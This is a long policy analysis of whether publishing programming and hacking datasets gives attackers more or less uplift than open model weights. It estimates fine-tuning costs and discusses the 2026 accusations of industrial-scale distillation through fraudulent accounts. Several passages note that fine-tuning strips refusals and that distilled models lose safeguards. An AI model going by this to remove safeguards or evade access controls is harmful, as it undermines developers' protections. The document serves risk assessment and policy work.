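Nobody has reported an attacker training a model on a public dataset, perhaps partly because a dataset takes more work to use than a finished model. Someone who downloads a programming dataset still needs a model to train on it, whereas downloaded weights provide a model that already runs.

### The two releases compared

| Property | Programming dataset | Open weights |
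|---|---|---|
| What the user must supply | A base model, training software and computing power | A machine that can run the model |
| Time before use | Hours or days of training | None after the download |
| Recall | Impossible after others copy it | Impossible after others copy them |
| Refusals | Usually none | Built in, but removable |
| Inspection | Anyone can read and search it | Anyone can test the model, but not read it |
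| Rebuilding from public sources | Often possible | Possible only by pretraining again |
| Value over time | Works with later models until they find it too easy | Falls as better models appear |

A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a single NVIDIA H100, a processor that AI developers commonly rent. Someone who downloads the weights can use the model immediately, without training it. A few datasets, such as the collection of WooYun vulnerability reports, are also useful without training, but a file of solved contest problems is of little use without it.

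Neither a dataset nor a model's weights can be taken back once published. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that developers cannot rescind access to published weights, and that people can pass them on privately after a hosting site removes them. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think tank's report on open-weight models, describes such models as having "no undo button". A dataset is even easier to keep and copy. CodeContests, for example, is only about 3 gibibytes. A person who has trained a model on a dataset can also delete the files and keep what the model learned. Authorities have slightly more control over a very large model, because the people who use it often depend on commercial data centres.

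Withdrawing an obscure file soon after publication may still work. GitHub told the NTIA that even public content is obscure by default and becomes widely available only when platforms and users spread it. A dataset from a famous laboratory, however, would spread within hours.

Models with published weights have usually been trained to refuse some requests, though anyone can undo that training by fine-tuning. A set of contest problems contains no refusals, and training a model on ordinary coding data can make it less likely to refuse. But a dataset of another model's answers may include that model's refusals unless the publisher filters them out.

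A dataset is much easier to inspect than a model's weights. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) describe searching NVIDIA's dataset of solved contest problems, before its release, for problems that resembled their test questions. They read the 90 closest matches and found no real overlap. An outsider could search the same files for exploit code. Nobody can search weights for an exploit, so outsiders have to run the model and see what it does.

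However, reading a dataset does not reveal how it will change a model. Ahmad and colleagues trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 151,251 correct solutions and another on the same number of incorrect ones. The copy trained on incorrect solutions scored 52.3 percent on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench and the other scored 47.0 percent, though someone reading the two datasets would probably have expected the reverse. The incorrect solutions came from harder problems, and their reasoning was evidently useful even though the final programs failed.

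A group can often rebuild a programming dataset. Ahmad and colleagues needed only four public collections of problems and an open-weight model, R1, to write the solutions. Rebuilding a model's weights would require repeating the pretraining, and the developers of the best open models rarely publish everything needed for that.

The largest difference is that people can apply a dataset to every model that comes out after it, although the dataset does nothing on its own. Ahmad and colleagues began with about 13,000 problems from CodeContests, which was then three years old. The problems were still useful, but they replaced the contestants' solutions with ones from a model that had not existed when DeepMind published the problems.

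Problems eventually stop being useful for training, because a model can learn nothing more from a problem through reinforcement learning once all its attempts pass, just as when they all fail. Solutions that models are trained to imitate can stop being useful sooner, when base models become better than whoever wrote the solutions.

A dataset is harder to test before release than weights are. A company that plans to publish weights can first train that exact model on hacking tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, although later data and agent software may still improve the model. A dataset's publisher can test it only on the base models available at the time. When DeepMind released CodeContests in 2022, it could not have tested how useful the dataset would be with R1's reasoning added, because R1 did not yet exist.

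### What it costs to train on a dataset

One argument for treating datasets as safer than weights is that most attackers lack the computing power to train a model. A standard approximation makes this easy to check:

training cost ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how each weight should change.

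The hacking trajectories in Cyber-Zero are a good test case because they are the sort of data an attacker would want. Zhuo and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion parameters on 9,464 trajectories, none longer than 32,768 tokens, and went through the set twice. If every trajectory had been of the maximum length, the cost would have been

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (9,464 × 32,768 × 2) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

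An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around 40 percent of its advertised peak, would finish in about 83 hours. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the whole training run would cost between $230 and $290.

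A single H100 does not have enough memory to adjust all the weights of a model this size, because the usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 gigabytes. The attacker would instead rent a machine with eight H100s for about ten hours and pay roughly the same. The formula also leaves out the computation for comparing each token with the ones before it, which could add about 50% for the longest trajectories. H100 prices also rose in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Even if all this doubled the bill, it would stay below $600.

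Training on a much larger dataset costs more, though still not a great deal. OpenCodeReasoning has 736,712 Python solutions, each written by R1 with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and Ahmad and colleagues trained on the set three times. By the same formula, training a 32-billion-parameter model this way takes at most about 4,800 hours on one H100, or $13,000 to $17,000. An organised criminal group could easily afford that, though many individuals could not spend so much on an experiment.

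So computing power is not much of a barrier to fine-tuning. The cost stops people with no money at all, and it may put off someone who would rather steal an account that gives access to a better model. Reinforcement learning costs more than the formula suggests, because the model has to write all its own attempts and the trainer has to run them, but a well-funded group can still afford it.

### What it costs to pretrain on a corpus

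The compute needed to train on raw code is a real barrier. The filtered version of The Stack v3 contains about 4.9 trillion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of it once would take about 9.4 × 10²³ operations, nearly 8,000 times as many as the Cyber-Zero run. A single H100 would need about 75 years. A thousand H100s could finish in 27 days if they ran without interruption, and the run would cost $1.8 million to $2.3 million at the October prices.

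The result would be a model that had seen little except code. Developers of strong general models use far more text. Training the same model on an assumed 30 trillion tokens would take 4 million processor-hours and cost $11 million to $14 million. A state or a large company could afford this. Few criminals could, and those few would have no reason to do it because they can download a comparable model for free.

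That free download supplies nearly all of the computation that goes into a fine-tuned model. If someone downloads a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on the Cyber-Zero trajectories, the model's developer has done about 48,000 times as much computation as the person fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning data are powerful only because strong open weights are already available. Without them, an attacker with a small programming dataset would first have to pay for pretraining.

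The NTIA expected the cost gap between customising a model and building one to keep widening. If it does, each new open-weight model will make existing datasets more useful to people who could never have built a model themselves, as long as the datasets contain something the model has not learned.

### Skill, failed runs and the cost of the data

The formula gives the price of one successful training run by someone who already knows which settings to use and has the data ready. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to pay to find those settings and prepare the data.

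Some of the extra cost comes from unsuccessful experiments. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best way to build a dataset of worked reasoning. They compared 27 sources of coding questions, several ways of filtering answers, and different teacher models. Each test used 31,600 examples and a 7-billion-parameter model. If the examples averaged 8,000 tokens, a single pass would take about seven hours on an H100 and cost $20 to $26. A thousand such runs would cost at least $20,000, excluding the cost of the teachers' answers. Guha and colleagues call this kind of exploration "prohibitively expensive for many researchers".

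Many of the experiments also gave results an expert might not have guessed. Checking the answers and discarding bad ones brought no significant improvement. Drawing questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing sixteen. Without the published recipe, a newcomer relying on intuition could waste months filtering answers and mixing sources.

Making a dataset can cost far more than training a model on it. For Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues ran three simulated attempts for each of 6,188 write-ups, about 18,600 in all, and kept roughly half. The WMDP datasets cost more than $200,000, several hundred times as much as the Cyber-Zero training run.

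Publishing a dataset spares an attacker the cost of making it. The attacker still has to pay for computing power, but no longer has to write the problems, build the tests, pay for the teacher's answers or find out which answers are useful. In the earlier invented example, making the data costs $50,000 and training costs only $290. A free dataset would therefore reduce the attacker's bill by more than 99 percent, and the remaining $290 would be a weak safeguard.

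How much work a published dataset saves others depends on which part of the data was hard to produce. Anyone who can run R1 can generate new answers to old contest problems, but good problems are harder to find. Ahmad and colleagues got their largest gains by adding more varied and difficult problems, and their model was still improving when they ran out. They suggested that researchers might need new ways to write or collect hard problems. Publishing thousands of new, hard problems with reliable tests therefore saves other developers, and potentially attackers, much more work than publishing new answers to CodeContests.

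### Datasets of a stronger model's outputs

A dataset of a stronger model's answers falls between the two kinds of release. It passes on some of what the model can do without giving away its weights. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation originally had a narrower, technical meaning, in which the smaller model, or student, learns to match all the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, the penalty at each position is

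−Σᵥ q(v) log p(v).

A published dataset rarely includes those probabilities. It contains only the token sampled from the teacher, so the penalty is −log p(v) for that token. Averaged over many answers from the same teacher, this penalty approaches the full sum. A dataset with many answers to each problem therefore conveys more of the teacher's behaviour than one with a single answer to each. OpenCodeReasoning has about 25 answers per problem, and Guha and colleagues found that sampling several answers to each question from the teacher led to large gains.

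Student models can get close to their teachers on the kind of task in the dataset. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved by R1 and by three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's answers in OpenCodeReasoning.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 98.5 | 79.8 | 37.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 98.2 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 61.8 |
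| Qwen2.5, 14B | 97.6 | 74.4 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 95.4 | 64.0 | 18.0 | 51.3 |

The 32B model scored less than four points below its teacher, R1, which is about twenty times its size. All three students nearly matched R1 on easy problems but fell further behind as difficulty increased, and the 7B model solved only half as many hard problems as R1. Guha and colleagues trained a 7B version of Qwen2.5 on 1.2 million examples and raised its score on a different set of LiveCodeBench problems from 16.3 to 51.7 percent. Most of those examples were not about programming. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) counts 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 coding and 100,000 science questions.

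These effects are large, but they concern contest problems, and neither team tested its models on hacking. They also matter mainly to people who cannot run R1 itself.

Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, produced better training data than R1 even though it scored lower on the same benchmarks. So even if a company stops outsiders from copying its best model's answers, they can still make good training data with a modest open-weight model, at least for tasks that model already does well.

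If the teacher is a closed model, publishing its answers does remove a control. The company that runs the model can watch for accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions and close them. Once the answers are public, people can use them without any contact with the company. SWE-smith's trajectories from a Claude model, for example, are available to people whom Anthropic would refuse as customers. The trajectories show how Claude fixes bugs, so any other skill they pass on is incidental.

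### The 2026 dispute over Chinese developers

The question of how much of a model can be copied from its answers became a diplomatic one in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In an April memo, the White House alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

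NSA, CISA and FBI, three US security agencies, made the most detailed accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies allege that all six took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because, like the formula above, it leaves out what the data would really have cost.

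Distillation is legal, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The American companies' terms limit the use of their models' answers to build competitors. Anthropic and the agencies object to false accounts, evasion of regional restrictions and breaches of those terms, not to distillation itself. Anthropic also warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

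China's government rejects the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and the ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University describes the White House memo as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests. Chinese officials were less absolute in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

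The same investigation leaves little doubt that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, some of which describe the practice openly. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. Reuters' sources disagree about how much such training has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

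Several independent writers side with the second view. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that a stronger model's answers are most useful early in fine-tuning, when a developer wants to introduce a new way of reasoning or an unfamiliar subject. Developers then use more data, filtering and a great deal of reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation has become less important as reinforcement learning has grown. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls answers from frontier models a "fantastic" starting point for reasoning but does not believe that Chinese laboratories would be badly hampered without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some companies, with independent laboratories affected most.

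American companies also learn from Chinese models. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the US laboratory Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model. It needed no false accounts because Moonshot had published the weights.

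The volumes Anthropic reported vary so much between companies that one answer is unlikely to fit them all. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, a fifth of the number of examples in OpenCodeReasoning. That is too few to explain much of DeepSeek's progress, though Anthropic could count only what it had detected on its own service. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax. Lambert puts a typical dataset for this stage of training at around a million questions, so MiniMax had enough for many such datasets. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax valued the newest model's answers highly.

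The US agencies and Lambert disagree about Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train it, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. The agencies may have intelligence that he lacks, but their dates are not always reliable. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but those two models came out months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

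Nobody has published an experiment that trains the same model with and without the American answers, which would settle the matter. The evidence supports the view that distillation speeds up work on particular skills and saves some companies a lot of money, but does not by itself produce a model as strong as Kimi K3. Kimi K3 did not write a single full exploit in the British and American government tests, which fits this view. Anthropic's list of what the three companies wanted from Claude includes coding, reasoning and tool use, but not hacking.

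Training on stolen answers also costs little compared with collecting them. At the October rental prices, one pass through ten billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model would cost less than $5,000. To collect the data, the companies allegedly ran thousands of accounts and paid for resellers and premium subscriptions. Anyone who uses a published dataset of a closed model's answers avoids that work and expense. One more public collection would make little difference to the companies in the dispute, which already have millions of such answers, but it would matter more to a small group that cannot collect its own.

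## What dataset publishers have decided and why

Publishers' statements about misuse show how they decide what to release, but are weak evidence that a release is safe, because few publishers have tested for the danger they dismiss.

### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model it had trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) examined how people might misuse it, partly to encourage other researchers to do the same for major projects. They concluded that Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development".

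Chen and colleagues tried several kinds of misuse with Codex. It was poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could supply parts of them. For example, it easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a directory, as both ransomware and backup tools do. It was worse at finding vulnerabilities than even rudimentary scanning tools, and they found no case in which it beat them. It was no better than an ordinary language model at writing phishing messages. They also watched online forums, where people were enthusiastic about models trained on code, especially freely available ones, but did not mention using them to write malware.

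The researchers came close to calculating marginal uplift when they compared Codex with the tools attackers already had, and they found no reason for attackers to switch. They saw one possible exception, malware that keeps changing its form so that antivirus programs do not recognise it. But they gave no success rates for their misuse tests, so readers cannot tell how far Codex was from being useful to a criminal.

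Chen and colleagues also limited their conclusion to the models' capability at the time. They expected sufficiently capable models to become very good at finding vulnerabilities, as frontier models since have. OpenAI could revise its judgement because it ran later versions of Codex for its customers. Running the models also allowed it to use the safeguards in the analysis, which were reviewing users, limiting their requests and monitoring what they do. The publisher of a dataset has none of these controls. Chen and colleagues released HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests, in the same paper, but their hazard analysis does not cover how it might be misused.

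### DeepMind's release of CodeContests

When DeepMind introduced AlphaCode in 2022, it published the contest data but not the model's weights. Li and colleagues at DeepMind warned that better coding tools could help people create new versions of malware that security software would miss, and that tools that make developers more productive also do so for those writing malicious code. They added that wanting to do good "is not itself a mitigation against harm".

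All these warnings are about models. The paper's broader impact discussion does not address whether releasing CodeContests would make the harms more likely. The closest it comes to arguing that the danger was small is a remark that the work had few direct applications outside programming contests. DeepMind gave only scientific reasons for publishing the data, and the licences in the *code contests* repository do not limit how people use its contents.

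*AlphaCode data materials* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) lists what DeepMind placed in a public archive that December. The archive holds the dataset, code for using it, code for a website that displays AlphaCode's solutions, and hand-checked results from two other benchmarks. It does not include AlphaCode's weights, and DeepMind did not explain why in the archive, the announcement or the paper's discussion of risks. DeepMind may have feared misuse, wanted to protect a commercial asset, or thought that few people could afford to run a system that generated up to millions of programs per problem. AlphaCode is a poor precedent for the view that data are safe to publish and weights are not, because DeepMind never said it held that view.

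### How authors answer the NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about any safeguards they have put in place for data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models and scraped datasets. Authors can answer yes, no, or N/A if the paper poses no such risk.

The guidelines for this item barely cover data. For risky models, they suggest usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. For scraped datasets, they recommend that authors describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. An author whose dataset contains only code could follow this advice in good faith without considering what a model might learn from that code. A separate item covers harm to society, but only where there is a direct path to it, and a programming dataset is several steps away from an attack.

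Four papers from 2025 and 2026 that released code datasets or benchmarks all answered N/A, but for different reasons. Four papers are too few to show what dataset publishers generally do.

In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained models to find and repair mistakes in programs. They released two of these models with a benchmark of broken programs, and argue that they released no models with "materially elevated misuse risk relative to the pretrained checkpoints we build on". This is the right comparison, because people can already download those checkpoints, but they tested their models on code and mathematics, not on hacking. Their results offer some indirect support, since the training did not make their 8-billion-parameter model better at writing programs from scratch. However, it did make the model better at locating a wrong symbol in a program,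 which is a very simple form of bug finding.

Other authors argue from where their data came from. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) released a dataset for writing Verilog, a language for designing chips, with reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1. The paper says the data came from public code and an open model, with "no risk of sensitive content leakage". That addresses the danger of exposing private content, which is different from the danger of teaching a model to do harm. A public origin also doesn't show that the finished dataset adds nothing. The paper itself says that good pairs of descriptions and code are scarce in chip design, and it describes an elaborate method for making them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset beat R1, which is almost a hundred times its size, by 8.1 points on one benchmark. The dataset evidently contained something that people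 did not already have, though nothing suggests it would interest an attacker.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MHRC-Bench*, released about 45,000 files of hardware code for training. They write in the paper's checklist that their materials "do not pose a high risk for misuse", including malware, but report no test of this. They did measure a large gain in ordinary skill. One 7-billion-parameter model filled 10–16 percent of gaps in hardware code exactly right before training and 27–39 percent after, depending on the language. Elsewhere in the checklist, they admitted that they had not reported statistical uncertainty or fully verified their licences. Those items concern specific things that an author has either done or not done. The misuse item requires safeguards only if the author already believes the risk is high, so it is easy to answer without checking anything.

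*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) makes the firmest denial, describing its dataset as "posing no risk of malicious misuse". The dataset has about 124,000 questions that test whether a model knows how functions differ between versions of three Python libraries, and that subject matter makes the denial believable. The paper's stated reason, that the dataset only evaluates models, is weaker because anyone who downloads an evaluation set can train on it.

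None of the four answers is based on a measurement of offensive skill. The experiments with software-repair data suggest that all four are probably correct, but the authors had no evidence of their own.

Zhuo and colleagues did have evidence, because they built Cyber-Zero to improve hacking and measured a clear gain. They say in their impact statement that the same abilities could serve attackers, and that generating training data without real target machines could make it easier for newcomers to train hacking agents for defence or attack. They do not estimate how much easier. They still favour open research "balanced with appropriate safeguards", but name no safeguard that they applied themselves, so admitting the risk seems to have had little effect on what they published.

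### Reasons to publish and reasons to hold back

Publishing data lets outsiders find mistakes. Because the HumanEval and APPS collections were public, DeepMind's researchers could check by hand whether programs that passed the tests were actually correct. They then published their judgments so that others could check them too. If the data behind a coding model are secret, nobody outside the company can repeat its experiments or search the files for malicious code.

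Public datasets also help people who can't pay for private ones. A leading laboratory or a state that wants hacking tools can buy a private collection, but a university usually can't, and neither can a small company that wants to scan confidential code with a model it runs itself. Zhu and colleagues trained their chip-design model in 2,656 processor-hours, which many universities could afford. If publishers stopped releasing such data, the most dangerous attackers would lose little, while competition would narrow to companies that already have the data. Defenders would also lose training material. Zhuo and colleagues argue that models trained on hacking tasks can help developers fix vulnerabilities before their software ships.

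The case for caution is that publication is permanent, but the judgement behind it can become outdated. The conclusion about Codex was reasonable in 2021 but would be wrong about today's models. A publisher who waits can still withhold the data if next year's base models turn out to learn something dangerous from it.

A publisher gets the citations and goodwill from a release, while strangers suffer the harm if it helps an attacker, so even honest publishers are likely to look less hard for harm than they should. Defenders may also gain less than it first appears, because after a flaw is found, somebody has to write a patch and every user has to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. The gain in hacking skill from security data has been measured, so its publishers have little reason to assume that the risk is negligible.

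The arguments for openness and for caution are both stronger for some data than for others. Almost every argument for openness applies to contest problems, and the case for caution is weakest there because no experiment has shown that training on them makes a model better at hacking. For worked exploits, people mostly disagree about whether researchers and defenders need completely open files or could manage with more limited access.

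### Precautions short of withholding a dataset

A publisher can filter dangerous material out of a dataset, just as the developer of the Beam model removed exploit collections and malware source code from its training data. Publishers already filter for other reasons. Zhu and colleagues cut about 150,000 examples to 87,000, mainly by dropping those that were too easy or too similar to test questions. A filter for exploits would find almost nothing to remove in a set of contest problems. In data from real repositories, it could remove both attacks and the security fixes that defenders need to teach a model how to patch. An attacker could also easily evade the filter by collecting the missing files from the same public repositories.

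Publishers can also withhold the solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, APPS has 10,000 problems but correct solutions only for the half meant for training. That was presumably to keep the test fair, but the same approach could limit misuse if the solutions were hard to recreate. Solutions to contest problems with good tests are easy to recreate, because a model can write its own programs and run them. The Verilog dataset's checker, by contrast, compares each new circuit with the original code, so someone without the originals would have nothing to check against. A model can often tell whether an exploit worked, so a skilled group could rediscover withheld exploits by trial and error, though a beginner might not. Withholding exploits would also make it harder for defenders to confirm that a patch holds and for researchers to verify a result. O'Brien and colleagues accepted a similar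 drawback when they withheld the biology documents that their filter had removed.

Some publishers grant access on request. Zhang and colleagues trained their main model on code data that NVIDIA offers only to people who accept its licence, and they did not share the files. They do not say why NVIDIA restricts access, and the reason may have nothing to do with misuse. Restricted access slows down honest researchers, and anyone who wants to repeat the experiment exactly must also apply. An attacker could apply under a false name or get a copy from an approved user. More simply, an attacker could download the model's weights, which Zhang and colleagues published and which contain much of what the model learned from the restricted data.

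Security researchers routinely delay publishing the details of individual vulnerabilities. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. During the delay, attackers can learn about the flaw only by finding it themselves or stealing the report, and once users have installed the patch, the details are much less useful to attackers. Publishers of vulnerability datasets could follow the same rule, though researchers would then get older examples. Delaying a programming dataset achieves much less, because there is no patch to wait for. It would help only if defenders got the data first and used the time well.

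Finally, a publisher can train a model on the data and test its hacking ability before deciding. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, and the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. None of the four papers that answered N/A reports such a test of its dataset, although three of them involved training models, so only the hacking test was missing. Zhuo and colleagues' evaluation software runs more than 300 hacking challenges in under five hours. Training a comparison model on neutral data need not take much computing time either. Each of the main training runs by Zhang and colleagues took about an hour on four processors.

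Such a test is the least burdensome precaution for everyone except the publisher, because it takes nothing away from researchers or defenders. It only informs the decision, so it doesn't stop anyone by itself. A test with 300 challenges could reveal a large gain but would probably miss a gain of 3 points. The publisher or somebody else would also have to repeat the test as base models improve.

### What the law covers in late 2026

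Publishers mostly choose these precautions themselves. The main AI laws place duties on developers of models and systems, and none requires a safety review before someone publishes a programming dataset.

| Law | Whom it binds | Does it reach a public dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly those who provide or use AI systems, and providers of general-purpose models | Only through a developer who trains on it |
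| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | No |
| US export rules | Anyone exporting controlled goods, software or technology | Generally not, if anyone may download and share it |

The EU act regulates training data through rules for AI developers. The provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training data, and the maker of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must meet data-quality standards. Companies that supply components for high-risk systems must share information with the maker. The act exempts components other than general-purpose models that a supplier publishes under a free and open-source licence, and its introductory text counts data among such components.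 In California, AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, and it too places no duty on the data's original publisher.

Most people who fine-tune a model on a published dataset would also fall outside these laws. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If a 32-billion-parameter model was originally trained on 30 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on the Cyber-Zero trajectories takes about 1/48,000 of the original computing power. California counts the original training and later fine-tuning together. For this model the total is about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a seventeenth of the threshold, and a model that far below the threshold can still be useful to an attacker.

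The US came closest to export controls on AI models in January 2025, with a rule covering the weights of the most powerful closed models. It did not cover open weights, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The older export regulations control some technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. They also exclude most technology and software published without restrictions on sharing. An owner who shares a security dataset only with approved researchers abroad could therefore need a licence, but would probably not need one to put the same files online for everyone.

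Copyright and contract law affect dataset publishers far more often. Cipollone and colleagues used only repositories with permissive licences and tracked the terms of each one. None of the four papers took as much care over misuse. A company whose model wrote the answers in a dataset may also object under its terms of use.

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply an article for use in hacking, and defines an article to include "any program or data held in electronic form". The supplier must intend the criminal use or believe it likely. Someone who publishes working exploits for software that nobody has patched yet might believe it likely, while a publisher of contest problems would have no reason to.
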